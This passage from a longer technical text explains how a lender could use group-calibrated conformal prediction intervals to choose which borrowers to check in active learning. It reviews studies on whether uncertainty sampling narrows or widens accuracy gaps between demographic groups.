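Suppose the loan consultancy again has 10,000 past borrowers and money for 500 background checks. It knows each borrower's group and wants to predict the sum repaid. With group-calibrated CQR, the steps are:

1. Draw a seed set at random within each group and check those borrowers.
2. Split each group's seed borrowers at random into a training set and a calibration set.
3. Fit the lower and upper quantile models on the training borrowers from all groups.
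4. In each group, score the calibration borrowers and find the group's correction Q.
5. Compute an interval for everyone left in the pool and rank them by its width.
6. Query the borrowers with the widest intervals and add their outcomes to the training set.
7. Refit both models, score the same calibration borrowers again and find a new Q for each group. Repeat from step 5 until the budget is gone.

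Step 7 uses no new calibration labels, but the lender can't skip it, because the old Q describes the errors of the old models.

The lender also needs the quantile models. If it instead used absolute errors with one correction per group, everyone in a group would have the same interval width, and the lender would query everyone in one group before anyone in the other.

### What calibration by group changes

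For a person with features x in group a, the interval runs from lower(x) − Q to upper(x) + Q, where Q is the correction for that group. Its width is

$$w(x,a)=\big[\text{upper}(x)+Q_a\big]-\big[\text{lower}(x)-Q_a\big]=\text{upper}(x)-\text{lower}(x)+2Q_a.$$

Write r for the raw width, upper(x) − lower(x). Two members of the same group share the same Q, so it cancels when the lender compares them. For one person from each group, the difference is

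$$w_A-w_B=r_A-r_B+2(Q_A-Q_B).$$

Using a single Q for everyone therefore doesn't change the ranking. Using a separate Q for each group shifts the groups relative to each other but doesn't change the order within a group.

In this example, the lender has four borrowers and can afford two queries:

| Borrower | Raw width | Width if Q is 1 for everyone | Width if Q is 0.5 in A and 2.2 in B |
|---|---|---|---|
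| A1 | 10 | 12 | 11 |
| A2 | 8 | 10 | 9 |
| B1 | 9 | 11 | 13.4 |
| B2 | 7 | 9 | 11.4 |

The lender queries A1 and B1 with the pooled correction, but B1 and B2 with group corrections. B2 overtakes A1 when group B's correction exceeds group A's by more than 1.5. The difference here is 1.7, so an error of little more than 0.2 in either correction could change who gets the second query.

A large Q means the raw intervals were too narrow for that group. Cresswell and colleagues observe that hard-to-predict groups tend to have coverage below the target and need larger sets to reach it. Calibration by group will therefore tend to send more queries to groups where the model was overconfident. It can't help an individual whose raw interval is misleadingly narrow compared with others in the same group.

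The corrections effectively determine how many queries each group gets, and the raw widths determine which members of the group are queried. A lender who doesn't trust the corrections could fix each group's share of the budget and still rank by raw width within each group.

BFQR has a separate correction for each outcome bin, so it can also change the order within a group. The first row below is the borrower from the earlier three-bin example, whose group had corrections of 300, −100 and 400 euros. The second row is another member of that group.

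| Raw range | Raw width | Parts kept | Final width |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,200 to 3,500 | 2,300 | 900 to 1,000 and 1,300 to 3,900 | 2,700 |
| 200 to 2,550 | 2,350 | 0 to 2,450 | 2,450 |

The second borrower has the wider raw range but the narrower final interval. Because BFQR tends to cover hard-to-predict outcomes less often, a lender who ranked people by final interval width might pass over the borrowers whose outcomes the model predicts badly, even though those outcomes could be useful to label. Fixing the coverage rate of every bin in advance would avoid this, but it would require enough calibration labels in each combination of group and bin.

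### Labels that go into calibration

In split conformal prediction, a calibration label can't also train the model, and this affects small groups most. Suppose group B makes up 6% of borrowers and the lender draws 50 seed borrowers from the whole pool instead of group by group. About three will come from B, and one or two of those will go into the calibration set. A 90% coverage target needs at least nine calibration labels from B, so the correction for B is infinite, and so is the width of its intervals. Every member of B then ranks above every member of A, and the lender would use its remaining 450 checks on B's roughly 600 borrowers, in no meaningful order. More checks wouldn't solve the problem, because their labels go into the training set.

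Drawing the seed set within each group prevents this, but nine calibration borrowers still give only a rough estimate of Q. Suppose the scores in both groups follow the same normal distribution, with a standard deviation of 1. With nine calibration borrowers, Q averages 1.49 and varies between draws with a standard deviation of 0.60. With 99, it averages 1.30 with a standard deviation of 0.17. The interval width contains 2Q, so it doubles both the difference in averages and the random error. The smaller group would therefore get extra queries simply because it had fewer calibration labels.

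Lowering the coverage target is the easiest remedy. At 80%, the lender needs only four calibration borrowers per group for a finite interval, and at 50% only one, although more would make the estimate steadier. The lender doesn't need 90% coverage to rank people, but a ranking by 50% intervals doesn't account for rare, large losses.

Another remedy is *full conformal prediction*, which uses every labelled example for both training and calibration but requires a lot of computation. For each person in the pool, the lender would have to refit the model once for every outcome that person might have. With 9,950 people and 100 possible sums, that is 995,000 fits before each round of queries. Prinster, Stanton and colleagues point out in *Conformal Validity Guarantees Exist for Any Data Distribution* (2024) that some models, such as linear ridge regression, have a formula that avoids refitting for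 each outcome.

Cross-conformal methods fit models with some examples left out and score each example using a model that was not trained on it. *AK-MCS-C2* (2026) uses intervals built this way to choose which engineering simulations to run next.

Reusing labels doesn't guarantee a good ranking. *Conformal prediction for full and sparse polynomial chaos expansions* (2026) tested intervals for models that approximate slow engineering simulations. Full conformal intervals tended to be wider where the model's true error was larger, but width correlated more strongly with error for bootstrap intervals, which come from refitting the model on random resamples of the data. A lender could therefore use bootstrap widths to rank people within a group and keep conformal prediction for comparing groups.

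### Calibrating after the queries have begun

Queried labels make poor calibration labels because the people an algorithm queries don't resemble the population. Bui, Maifeld-Carucci and Liu (2025), in *Calibrated Uncertainty Sampling for Active Learning*, give the example of predicting a US presidential election. The initial voters may come from the whole country, but a search for the most informative ones could concentrate on New York State. In lending, predictions for the queried borrowers would probably have unusually large errors, and a correction based on those errors would make everyone else's intervals too wide.

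Leaving the calibration set unchanged doesn't fully solve the problem either. Chau, Zargarbashi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Prediction-Set Size*, point out that the calibration set influences the ranking, which determines the labels the lender buys to train the next model. After the first round, the model therefore depends on the calibration set, and the ordinary guarantee no longer applies. With group-calibrated CQR the damage is probably small, because the calibration set affects the ranking only through the difference between the groups' corrections. A lender who wants to report the final model's coverage should still measure it on separate random labels that never influenced a query. Chau and colleagues set aside 250 to 1,000 labels for this.

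The lender can also correct for the selection by weighting the calibration examples. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) explains that examples get more weight if they are more typical of the people the intervals will apply to. If an algorithm was five times as likely to query one borrower as another, the first borrower should count a fifth as much when the lender calibrates for the whole pool.

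These weights require the lender to know every borrower's chance of being queried, and no weight can make up for a chance of zero. The lender therefore has to replace "query the widest interval" with a lottery. Prinster and colleagues use one of the form

$$P(\text{query }x)\propto e^{\lambda u(x)},$$

where u is a measure of uncertainty and λ controls how strongly the lottery favours uncertain cases. At λ = 0, everyone has the same chance. If u is the group-calibrated width in the four-borrower example and λ is 0.5, the chances are 56% for B1, 21% for B2, 17% for A1 and 6% for A2.

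*Conformal Prediction Under Feedback Covariate Shift for Biomolecular Design* (2022) derived weights for a single round in which earlier labels influence the next choice. Prinster and colleagues extended them to many rounds. In their active learning experiments, they chose examples by a lottery that favoured those with the highest variance under a Gaussian process, a model that estimates the uncertainty of its predictions. They assigned each new label to training or calibration by coin flip. Over 70 queries and 350 repetitions, their method kept coverage at the target on every data set. Unweighted split conformal prediction, the single-round weights and a method that adjusts the intervals after each miss all lost coverage.

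Exact weights soon become impractical to compute because the calculation includes different orders in which the data could have arrived. With 32 initial calibration examples, it has about 5 × 10¹⁵ terms after ten queries. The experiments used an approximation that includes only the last three steps, which reduces the number of terms to about 69,000. A larger problem is that the intervals are sometimes infinitely wide, as in the protein-design experiments. Prinster and colleagues could prevent this by limiting the query probabilities, but doing so also limits how much the lender can focus on uncertain cases.

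Their guarantee covers the next example the lottery selects, averaged over all groups. Comparing interval widths across groups requires coverage within each group in the pool, which they did not test. A lender with a small budget would do better to buy some random labels within each group throughout the labeling process and keep them out of training. These labels need no weights, though they are less informative for the model.

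### Width that more labels cannot reduce

A prediction interval has to allow for noise in the outcome as well as for the model's ignorance. Suppose the errors are normally distributed, so an ideal 90% interval is 3.29 standard deviations wide. The lender is considering these two borrowers:

| | Borrower A | Borrower B |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation from noise | 300 | 600 |
| Standard deviation that labels could remove | 400 | 100 |
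| Total standard deviation | 500 | 608 |
| Interval width now | 1,645 | 2,001 |
| Width with unlimited labels | 987 | 1,974 |

A ranking by width favours borrower B, but unlimited labels would narrow B's interval by only 27 euros, compared with 658 for A.

The problem may be worse with CQR. Its raw widths adapt to varying noise, which *Conformalized Quantile Regression* (2019) presents as a main advantage. The model's own error affects the width mainly through Q, which is the same for everyone in a group. Ranking people within a group by CQR width is therefore closer to ranking them by noise than by what the lender could learn from labeling them.

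Chau and colleagues showed in a simulation that conformal uncertainty doesn't disappear with more data. The data had three classes and some label noise. With 30,000 examples for training and another 30,000 for calibration, one of their uncertainty scores averaged 0.1625, close to the 0.1629 a perfect model would have scored.

Instead of ranking people by width, the lender could estimate how much each new label would narrow the intervals. *Conformal Prediction Sets Quantify Information Gain* (Zhang and Bates, 2026) provides some theoretical support for this. It proves that the reduction in the average size of prediction sets approximates a measure of information gained, apart from errors in the model and calibration. The proof concerns the gain from additional features, so applying it to additional labels is an extrapolation. This approach would also take a lot of computation, because with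 9,950 candidates and ten possible outcomes for each, the lender would have to refit the model 99,500 times to choose one borrower.

Recording each group's average width after every batch is a much easier check. If a group has received 100 labels and its intervals are hardly narrower, noise is a likely explanation. A model that is too simple for the group could produce the same pattern, so the lender should try a more flexible one before giving up on labels.

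### Experiments with conformal query scores

Bui and colleagues found some evidence that calibration matters for choosing queries. They distorted a digit classifier's confidence by a different random factor for each image, then queried the images with the lowest confidence. Over 50 rounds of ten queries, this approach produced a less accurate model than their own method, which first queries images whose confidence seems least trustworthy. The distortion scrambled the ranking of individual images. A group correction changes only the order between groups, so it could repair much less.

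Chau and colleagues ran the closest test of conformal scores as query rules. They used classification tasks, in which the size of a prediction set takes the place of interval width. They trained random forests on three data sets of handwritten digits and one of letters, starting with 100 to 500 labels and adding 300 more in batches of ten. The table gives percentage accuracy, averaged over the whole process, for ten repetitions. *Least confidence* queries the example whose most likely label has the lowest probability. LAC builds prediction sets from the labels' probabilities, while SAPS relies mainly on the labels' ranking.

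| Query rule | Digits 1 | Digits 2 | Digits 3 | Letters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least confidence | 95.68 | 96.07 | 93.57 | 79.56 |
| Entropy | 95.38 | 95.23 | 93.35 | 78.89 |
| Set size at 90% coverage, LAC | 93.17 | 94.29 | 92.00 | 79.79 |
| Set size at 90% coverage, SAPS | 95.45 | 96.01 | 93.54 | 80.21 |
| Plausibility of the runner-up label, SAPS | 95.69 | 96.17 | 93.73 | 79.63 |

No rule performed best in every case. Set size did poorly on digits with LAC, perhaps because it can take only a few values and leaves many examples tied. Interval width doesn't have this drawback. The finer conformal score in the last row was always within 0.16 points of least confidence.

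The comparison favors the conformal scores because it leaves out the labels used for calibration. Chau and colleagues used between 500 and 2,000 labels to calibrate scores that guided only 300 queries. Least confidence needed none of these labels. On the letters data, adding them to the training set would have let least confidence start with 2,500 labels instead of 500. A lender with 500 checks in total could not have run the conformal version.

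Nguyen, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Cross-Modal Active Learning*, report a small gain on images with CCMA, a method that builds prediction sets from two models, one that works with images alone and one trained on both images and text. CCMA favours images on which the two models disagree or the image-only model is uncertain, then selects a varied batch. After 20 rounds on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 categories, its accuracy averaged 91.6% over five runs, 0.3 points above the best competing method. The gain may not come from conformal prediction, since CCMA also benefits from a second model and varied batches. Its main experiments also set the thresholds to give sets of a chosen average size, not a chosen coverage.

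Neither Chau and colleagues nor Nguyen, Jung and colleagues compared demographic groups in these experiments. *FairBED* (2026) did, but without conformal scores. It started from four labels, one for each combination of group and outcome, and acquired up to 400 one at a time. The datasets included census incomes, with sex as the sensitive attribute, and student graduation, with gender. Over 24 repetitions, it measured the demographic parity gap of models trained on the chosen data. Adding selection by pooled and by group-calibrated interval widths to a design like this would show whether calibrating by group helps, provided the calibration labels counted towards the labelling budget.

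### When noisy examples are worth querying

Experiments by Hofman, Damke and colleagues (2026) seriously challenge the theoretical case against querying noisy examples. *probly* presents a software package for measuring uncertainty and uses it to compare query rules. On two tabular data sets, they started with labels for 1,000 randomly chosen examples and labelled 1,000 more in each of ten rounds, repeating the process ten times. They tested each method with its own uncertainty score, with random selection and with two standard rules, including margin sampling, which queries examples whose two most likely labels have similar probabilities.

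On the tabular data, the uncertainty methods that performed best only calibrate a model's probabilities. These methods capture only irreducible uncertainty, which in principle should not justify requesting a label. Scores of total uncertainty also consistently beat scores of reducible uncertainty. But none of the uncertainty methods beat an ordinary model with margin sampling, and most did not beat one with random selection.

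On CIFAR-10, a set of photographs in ten categories, choosing samples by total uncertainty worked at least as well as choosing them by reducible uncertainty, but the gap was smaller than on one of the tabular data sets. Ensembles of several models beat a single model with margin sampling, mainly because ensembles predict better. They matched the single model even when their samples were chosen at random.

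Hofman and colleagues suggest that irreducible uncertainty is high near the boundary between two classes, where a label helps the model place the boundary. They add that reducible uncertainty may have done badly because existing methods estimate it poorly. Both explanations are plausible, but the experiments don't show which one accounts for the result. The benchmark also started with 1,000 labels, compared with the consultancy's 50, and did not compare demographic groups.

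The boundary explanation offers little reassurance about a group whose outcomes are noisy everywhere. Its members would have wide intervals even far from the decision boundary, so the lender could spend much of its budget on them without changing who gets a loan. *AK-MCS-C2* reduces this risk by considering only designs whose interval includes the threshold between safety and failure, and using half the interval's width as the query score. A lender could likewise rank only borrowers whose interval includes the sum at which a loan breaks even. If that sum were 2,500 euros, a borrower with an interval from 3,000 to 5,000 euros would not be considered for a check.

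## Testing whether uncertainty sampling widens the gap between groups

Uncertainty sampling can narrow the accuracy gap between groups, leave it unchanged or widen it. Which happens depends largely on how close the first model places a group's members to its decision boundary, the line between predicting "yes" and predicting "no". The algorithm selects people near that line for labeling and skips people far from it, even those the model gets wrong.

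### How the gap narrows or persists

Models are often less certain about under-represented groups, as *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) notes when discussing systems that hand uncertain cases to a person. Uncertainty sampling can therefore select more samples from a small group than its share of the data. If the group's outcomes are predictable, the model learns a lot from these labels and the gap between groups narrows.

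A group with noisy outcomes also attracts queries, but the model learns little from them. Both patterns appear in an experiment from *Label-Efficient Learning for Ground-Based Sky-Image Classification*, by Bou Dagher, Bu-Dager and Zegarlinski (2026). They started with 100 labelled photographs of seven types of sky and queried those the model was least confident about. Skies with mixed clouds made up 3.5% of the pool but about 22% of the first 199 queries. With 1,000 labels, the model's F1 score for mixed skies (a combination of precision and recall, where 1 is perfect) was 0.50, compared with 0.39 when the labels were chosen at random within each type. The active learner also trained for longer than the random baseline, which may account for part of the gain. Stratocumulus clouds, which are easy to confuse with cumulonimbus, took about 720 of the last 1,998 queries, twice their share of the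 pool. Their F1 score was 0.61 with 1,000 labels and 0.60 with 3,999.

Noisy labels seem to waste queries more than they harm the model. Uy (2026), in *Hard Cases, Bad Labels*, flipped up to 30% of the labels in three tabular data sets, at random or more often near the boundary between classes. With correct labels, uncertainty sampling beat random selection by 1.1 to 1.8 percentage points of balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on the two classes. On breast cancer data, errors near the boundary reduced this advantage by about a point more than random errors did at most noise rates. The other two data sets showed no clear difference between the two kinds of error, and uncertainty sampling never did worse than random selection on average. But Uy did not compare groups, and a noisy group could use up queries that another group needed.

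A misleading shortcut can keep a group from being queried at all. Suppose that among a lender's past borrowers, most graduates repaid and most non-graduates did not, so the model learns to predict repayment from degrees. If non-graduates in group B usually repay, the model will be confidently wrong about them. Uncertainty sampling won't select these borrowers for labeling, so their labels won't be available to correct the model.

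A seed set that omits part of a group can have the same effect, but it doesn't always. Phillips and colleagues simulated four clusters at the corners of a square, with one class at the top and the other at the bottom. The seed set came only from the bottom-left and top-right clusters. A model trained on these two clusters draws its boundary diagonally through the two missing ones. The algorithm therefore queried the missing clusters, and the model's extra uncertainty about them fell. If they had been far from the boundary on the wrong side, the algorithm would not have queried them.

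### Two measures to track during labelling

*Uncertainty bias*, which Phillips and colleagues introduced, compares how often the model is certain about a group with how often it is certain about everyone else:

$$\text{uncertainty bias}(g)=1-\frac{P(\text{certain}\mid \text{in group }g)}{P(\text{certain}\mid \text{not in group }g)}.$$

Zero means that the model is certain equally often, and a positive value means that it is certain less often about group g.

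The *query enrichment ratio* compares a group's share of the queries with its share of the pool. Bou Dagher and colleagues define it for each batch as

$$E_g=\frac{Q_g/Q}{U_g/U},$$

where Q is the number of queries in the batch, U is the number of examples in the pool just before it, and the subscript g marks those from group g. A ratio of 1 means that the group receives queries in proportion to its size.

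Suppose a pool contains 900 people from a large group and 100 from a small one. The model is uncertain about 10% of the large group, and the lender queries everyone about whom it is uncertain:

| Share of small group that is uncertain | Uncertain people, large group | Uncertain people, small group | Small group's share of queries | Enrichment | Uncertainty bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 90 | 40 | 31% | 3.1 | 0.33 |
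| 2% | 90 | 2 | 2% | 0.2 | −0.09 |

The second row could describe a group that the model predicts well or one for which it makes wrong predictions with high confidence. Neither measure can distinguish the two without labels.

The table uses a fixed threshold for certainty, but Phillips and colleagues count a person as certain if the model's certainty about them is at or above the pool's median. About half the pool is therefore always certain, so their version compares groups but doesn't show whether the model is becoming more certain overall. It can also miss differences among the most uncertain people, who are the ones queried. For example, two groups could have an uncertainty bias of zero even if the next 50 queries all came from one of them.

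Enrichment should be calculated from the remaining pool because earlier queries change its make-up. In the first row of the table, 60 of the 870 people left after the queries (6.9%) belong to the small group. If the group then made up 10% of the next batch, its enrichment would be 1.45, even though 10% was its original share of the pool.

A single batch also gives an unreliable estimate of a small group's enrichment. If the lender drew 50 of the original 1,000 people at random, the small group would receive five queries on average, with a standard deviation of about two, so its enrichment could easily be anywhere from 0.2 to 1.8. Over 450 random queries, the usual range would be about 0.8 to 1.2.

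### Recidivism data

Phillips and colleagues applied uncertainty bias to records of 6,172 people arrested in Broward County, Florida. A logistic regression predicted whether each person would be arrested again within two years. After 2,000 queries, most of the difference in uncertainty between white and Hispanic defendants had disappeared, but predictions for Black defendants were still considerably less certain. Group size can't explain this, because the data included more Black defendants (3,175) than white ones (2,103).

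To test how much the starting labels mattered, Phillips and colleagues drew 150 random seed sets of 400 people and made 1,500 queries from each. Within every racial group, runs that started with a higher uncertainty bias tended to end with a higher one. The starting value accounted for 26% of the variation in the final value for Black defendants, 24% for white defendants and 12% for Hispanic defendants. They concluded that active learning perpetuates biases in the initial data, and advised researchers to correct those biases before the first query.

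The seed set had a lasting effect, but it probably did not cause the difference between racial groups, because the groups ended up in the same order of uncertainty even though the seed sets were random. Noise is a plausible explanation, since more labels won't make the model's predictions certain for people whose true chance of rearrest is near 50%.

The experiment also does not show whether uncertainty sampling widened the gap. It had no random-selection baseline, and it measured how certain the model was about each group, not how accurate it was.

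### Synthetic letters in two colours

In *Can Active Learning Preemptively Mitigate Fairness Issues?*, Branchaud-Charron, Atighehchian and colleagues (2021) compared the accuracy of active learning with that of random selection. They generated images of the letters "a" and "d" in red or blue, with colour as the group. In one data set, most images of each letter had the same colour, so colour was a misleading shortcut for identifying the letter. In the other, colour was unrelated to the letter, but one colour was rare.

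They started with a network pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, and labelled 50 images per round. They chose the images using BALD, which estimates reducible uncertainty. To compute it, they ran the network 20 times on each image with different parts switched off at random (*Monte Carlo dropout*). They prioritised images on which the individual runs were confident but disagreed. The table shows results on a test set with equal numbers of each group, after labelling 10% of the data. Gaps are in percentage points.

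| Selection | Colour shortcut: accuracy gap | Colour shortcut: accuracy | Rare colour: accuracy gap | Rare colour: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 10.7 | 87.2% | 4.7 | 88.5% |
| Random, balanced by colour | 10.3 | 86.9% | 2.4 | 90.7% |
| BALD | 3.6 | 91.7% | 2.1 | 94.1% |

BALD narrowed the gap and raised accuracy in both cases, without using colour to choose images. Balancing the colours narrowed the gap almost as much when one colour was rare, but barely helped against the shortcut. Breaking the shortcut requires labelling exceptions, such as a red "d" when most "d"s are blue, and a set with equal numbers of red and blue images can still contain very few of them.

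Branchaud-Charron and colleagues call the accuracy gap "predictive parity", a term that usually means equal precision across groups. They ran each experiment with only three random seeds. The reductions are about four and six times their standard errors, so chance is unlikely to explain them, but three runs give a poor estimate of the spread. A bigger limitation is that the correct letter was always known, so the experiment could not show what happens when one group's outcomes are noisy.

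### Birds and coloured digits

Pretraining may be essential to this result. In *Active Learning Helps Pretrained Models Learn the Intended Task*, Tamkin, Nguyen and colleagues (2022) used Waterbirds, a set of images in which 95% of land birds appear on land and 95% of waterbirds on water. A model can do well on such images by using only the background. To test whether a model had learned to recognise the birds, they used images where the background gave no clue.

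With a pretrained network, querying the images it was least confident about raised average accuracy by 11 points over random selection. Accuracy on birds with the wrong background rose by 25 points, because the algorithm queried many more of these images. Without pretraining, uncertainty sampling either didn't help or made the model worse. Tamkin and colleagues also found that a simple linear classifier could distinguish both bird types and backgrounds much better from the pretrained network's internal features than from those of the network without pretraining. A network can be uncertain about a conflict between bird and background only if it represents both.

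Nishikawa-Toomey, Kirsch and colleagues (2026), in *Active Learning of Robust Models*, argued that uncertainty-based querying fails when data contain misleading correlations. In their example, a real feature determines the label, and a shortcut feature usually agrees with the real one. Nearly all the training examples lie where the two agree, so the model learns a tilted boundary. It is then confident and wrong in large regions, which the algorithm does not query.

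Their mathematical analysis supports a weaker conclusion. In it, the label is +1 or −1, and the real feature equals the label plus noise with standard deviation σ. The shortcut does too for most people, but for a minority with share δ it points the opposite way. A standard linear classifier gives the real feature a weight of 1 and the shortcut a weight of

$$w=\frac{(1-2\delta)\,\sigma^2}{\sigma^2+4\delta(1-\delta)}.$$

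The majority's average score is 1 + w from the boundary, and the minority's is |1 − w|. The minority's average is always closer, so its cases are more uncertain on average. With δ = 0.1 and σ = 1, w is 0.59 and the distances are 1.59 and 0.41. The classifier misclassifies 36% of the minority and 9% of the majority. If the algorithm queries only cases very close to the boundary, the minority gets 21% of the queries, an enrichment of 2.1.

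This result depends on the real feature being reasonably informative. If its noise is raised to 10 and the shortcut's noise is cut to 0.3, the same kind of classifier misclassifies 99.9% of the minority, but the minority's enrichment is only 1.1, so uncertainty sampling is hardly better than random selection at finding minority members.

The experiments by Nishikawa-Toomey and colleagues also show that uncertainty sampling can help against a shortcut. One used coloured digits, with colour as the shortcut, and measured accuracy in the worst-served combination of colour and label. Another used tissue images from five hospitals and measured accuracy at the worst-served hospital. The table gives the average number of labels needed to reach each level:

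| Selection | Digits: 60% | Digits: 70% | Hospitals: 70% | Hospitals: 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | not reached | not reached | 35 | not reached |
| Entropy | 350 | 736 | 48 | 102 |

Entropy was slower than random selection only at the first level for the hospitals, when there were very few labels. It looks poor mainly in comparison with the paper's own method, which uses records of where images came from and needed 67 and 106 labels for the digits. So this study and the one by Branchaud-Charron and colleagues disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Both used pretrained networks, and in both, uncertainty sampling usually did better than random selection for the group for which the shortcut is misleading.

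### Seed sets that leave out a group

In *Active Learning for Finding a Needle in a Haystack*, Silcock and Löwe (2026) tested what happens when the seed set contains positive examples from only one group. They used a pretrained language model, started with a seed set of 100 documents, made 1,000 queries, and repeated each experiment 25 times. About 1% of the documents in each data set belonged to the target class.

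On news articles, the model had to find stories about world affairs or sport, but the seed set contained no sports stories. The final model recognised 90% of the sports stories when the least confident predictions were queried, compared with 56% under random selection.

The results were very different for hate speech directed at religious groups, where all the hateful comments in the seed set targeted Muslims. The table shows the share of hateful comments that the final model recognised. *Discriminative active learning* selects documents to label that look least like those already labelled.

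| Selection | Against Muslims | Against other religions | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 49% | 17% | 32 |
| Least confidence | 10% | 2% | 8 |
| BALD | 23% | 9% | 14 |
| Discriminative active learning | 53% | 55% | −2 |

Querying the least confident predictions narrowed the gap between groups more than random selection did, but it did so by making the model worse at recognising hate speech against every group. Judged by the gap alone, it would seem much fairer than random selection.

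Silcock and Löwe explain that the algorithm rarely queried hate speech against other religions because the model confidently classified it as harmless. Judging by their counts, this seems to be only part of the explanation. The pool held 240 such comments among about 31,500, so 1,000 random queries would find about eight. The least-confidence rule found about 27, roughly 3.5 times as many, but its model still recognised fewer of them. Even when the seed set included all the religions, the final model recognised only 5% of hate speech.

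One possible reason is that the rule also queried many harmless comments that resembled hate speech, which made the model less likely to label comments hateful. Whatever the cause, a high enrichment ratio doesn't guarantee that a group benefits.

Silcock and Löwe suggest that the results differed between the data sets because the model could separate the classes in the news articles but not in the hate speech. About 50 to 60% of the unlabelled articles that it assigned to the target class belonged there, compared with about 10% of the comments. When a model is that inaccurate, its uncertainty is a poor guide to which labels would help, even if it was pretrained.

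### Brain scans

Danaee and colleagues' study of brain scans shows how the result can depend on what the uncertainty score measures. In their synthetic scans, an extra deformation makes the left caudate harder to outline in Group 1. The groups are the same size, so neither is uncertain just because it is rare. They started with 10 labelled scans and added four at a time until they had 86. They tried starting sets split equally between the groups and 80/20 in each direction.

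Their first score averaged entropy over the whole scan. Choosing scans by this score selected more from Group 2, the easier group, and often performed worst on both accuracy and fairness. A scan contains about 2.2 million voxels (three-dimensional pixels), and the caudate, the structure the network is supposed to outline, occupies only a few thousand of them. Uncertainty elsewhere in the scan can therefore outweigh uncertainty about the caudate.

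Averaging entropy only in and around the predicted caudate reversed the pattern. The algorithm now selected more scans from Group 1, and the gap was smaller than with random selection. But random selection often gave the best average accuracy, especially early on.

Danaee and colleagues then multiplied the local entropy by a weight that increases as a group's performance falls. If the groups' average scores differ by one standard deviation, uncertainty in the worse-served group counts 2.7 times as much. With the stronger deformation, the final gap in the Dice score was 0.018, compared with 0.069 for whole-scan entropy. The weights require group labels. They are also based on scans the network has trained on, so they will understate the difference between groups if the network has memorised those scans.

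A lender could make a similar mistake by training one model to predict both repayment and, say, future income, then adding the two uncertainties. If incomes were more uncertain in group A, the lender would query that group more often without learning much about who repays.

### When to expect each result

The experiments that included random selection differ in several ways at once:

| Study | Data | Pretrained model | Query score | Result compared with random selection |
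|---|---|---|---|---|
| Branchaud-Charron and colleagues | Letters with a colour shortcut or a rare colour | Yes | BALD | Smaller accuracy gap |
| Tamkin and colleagues | Birds with misleading backgrounds | Yes | Least confidence | Higher accuracy on mismatched images |
| Nishikawa-Toomey and colleagues | Digits with a colour shortcut | Yes | Entropy | Higher worst-group accuracy |
| Silcock and Löwe | News, one topic missing from the seed set | Yes | Least confidence | Higher recall for the missing topic |
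| Silcock and Löwe | Hate speech, most targets missing from the seed set | Yes | Least confidence | Lower recall for all targets |
| Danaee and colleagues | Brain scans, one group harder | Apparently not | Whole-scan entropy | Less fair and usually less accurate |
| Danaee and colleagues | Brain scans, one group harder | Apparently not | Entropy near the caudate | Smaller gap, often lower accuracy |

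Entropy and least confidence also helped disadvantaged groups when a pretrained model could recognise the real feature, and BALD did badly on hate speech, so the choice between BALD and simpler scores does not explain the pattern. It seems to matter more whether the model can already separate the classes reasonably well and whether its uncertainty concerns the outcome of interest.

Uncertainty sampling does not always help rare groups. Bui and colleagues tested three common uncertainty scores on a set of photographs in which some categories were much rarer than others. All three gave lower accuracy than methods that select varied examples. They attribute this to poorly calibrated uncertainty, which skewed the selection. Their own calibrated score avoided most of the problem.

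Lending resembles few of the successful cases. Its data are usually tables, its models are often not pretrained, and its outcomes are noisy. The recidivism data are probably a closer match than coloured letters, but that study did not test random selection. Fraud detection offers a more encouraging example. *Look and You Will Find It*, by Weerts, Theunissen and Willemsen, studies fraud labels that over-represent people who had already attracted suspicion. Danaee and colleagues report that uncertainty sampling reduced differences in false positives in this simulated task because it explored under-represented groups. *FairBED* also compares entropy with random selection on tabular data. But a lender should test its own data before assuming that uncertainty sampling will help.

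### Running the test

The most direct test uses old data for which the lender already has labels:

1. Set aside a random test set within each group.
2. Hide the remaining labels and draw at least 20 different seed sets.
3. From each seed set, run uncertainty sampling and random selection with the same budget and the same training schedule.
4. Record each group's enrichment ratio and uncertainty bias after every batch.
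5. Compare the final models on the test set, reporting accuracy for each group as well as the gap.
6. Repeat the test with seed sets that leave out part of a group, such as its self-employed members.

The combination of enrichment and accuracy helps identify the cause:

| Enrichment | Group's accuracy compared with random selection | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Above 1 | Higher | The group was short of labels and the queries helped |
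| Above 1 | About the same | Noisy outcomes, or a model too simple for the group |
| Above 1 | Lower | The selected examples distort the model, as may have happened with hate speech |
| Below 1 | Low, with many confident errors | A misleading shortcut or a gap in the seed set |

The test set needs to be fairly large. When accuracy is near 85%, the measured accuracy gap has a standard error of about 5 points with 100 people per group and 1.6 points with 1,000. Averaging over many seed sets does not remove this error if every run uses the same test set.

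The lender should also run the test at the approval threshold it will use in practice. On data from a gamma-ray telescope, Uy found that uncertainty sampling improved balanced accuracy by 1.1 points. But when the threshold was set to allow at most 10% false positives, the same models had a true positive rate 9.2 points lower than models trained on randomly chosen samples. A lender concerned about the equal opportunity gap could miss a loss like this if it measured only accuracy.

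Old data may not include the people the lender used to refuse, so a replay can miss a shortcut that affects them. A few new labels can reveal a serious problem. In the earlier pool, the model was certain about 98 of the 100 people in the small group, and the lender could check 10 of those 98 at random. If the model were wrong about 30% of the 98, the chance of finding no errors would be less than 3%.

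## Scoring each sample for both accuracy and fairness

A lender that finds uncertainty sampling disadvantages one group can keep the same loop and change the score that ranks the pool. The new score combines the model's uncertainty about a borrower with how the borrower's label would affect fairness. This effect depends on the label, which the lender won't know until it has paid for the check.

### Expected unfairness

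*Fair Active Learning* (FAL), which Anahideh and colleagues first posted in 2020, gets around this by trying every label a person might have. For each borrower in the pool, the algorithm does the following:

1. Assume that the borrower repaid, add them to the training data with that label and retrain the model.
2. Measure the unfairness of the retrained model.
3. Do the same on the assumption that the borrower defaulted.
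4. Average the two results, weighting each by the current model's probability of that label.

If F is the unfairness of a model and C(i, k) is the model retrained with label k for borrower i, the expected unfairness is

$$E[F_i]=\sum_k P(y_i=k)\,F\big(C(i,k)\big).$$

The 2020 and 2021 versions print the same retrained model in every term of this sum. Anahideh and colleagues corrected this indexing error in the 2022 journal version.

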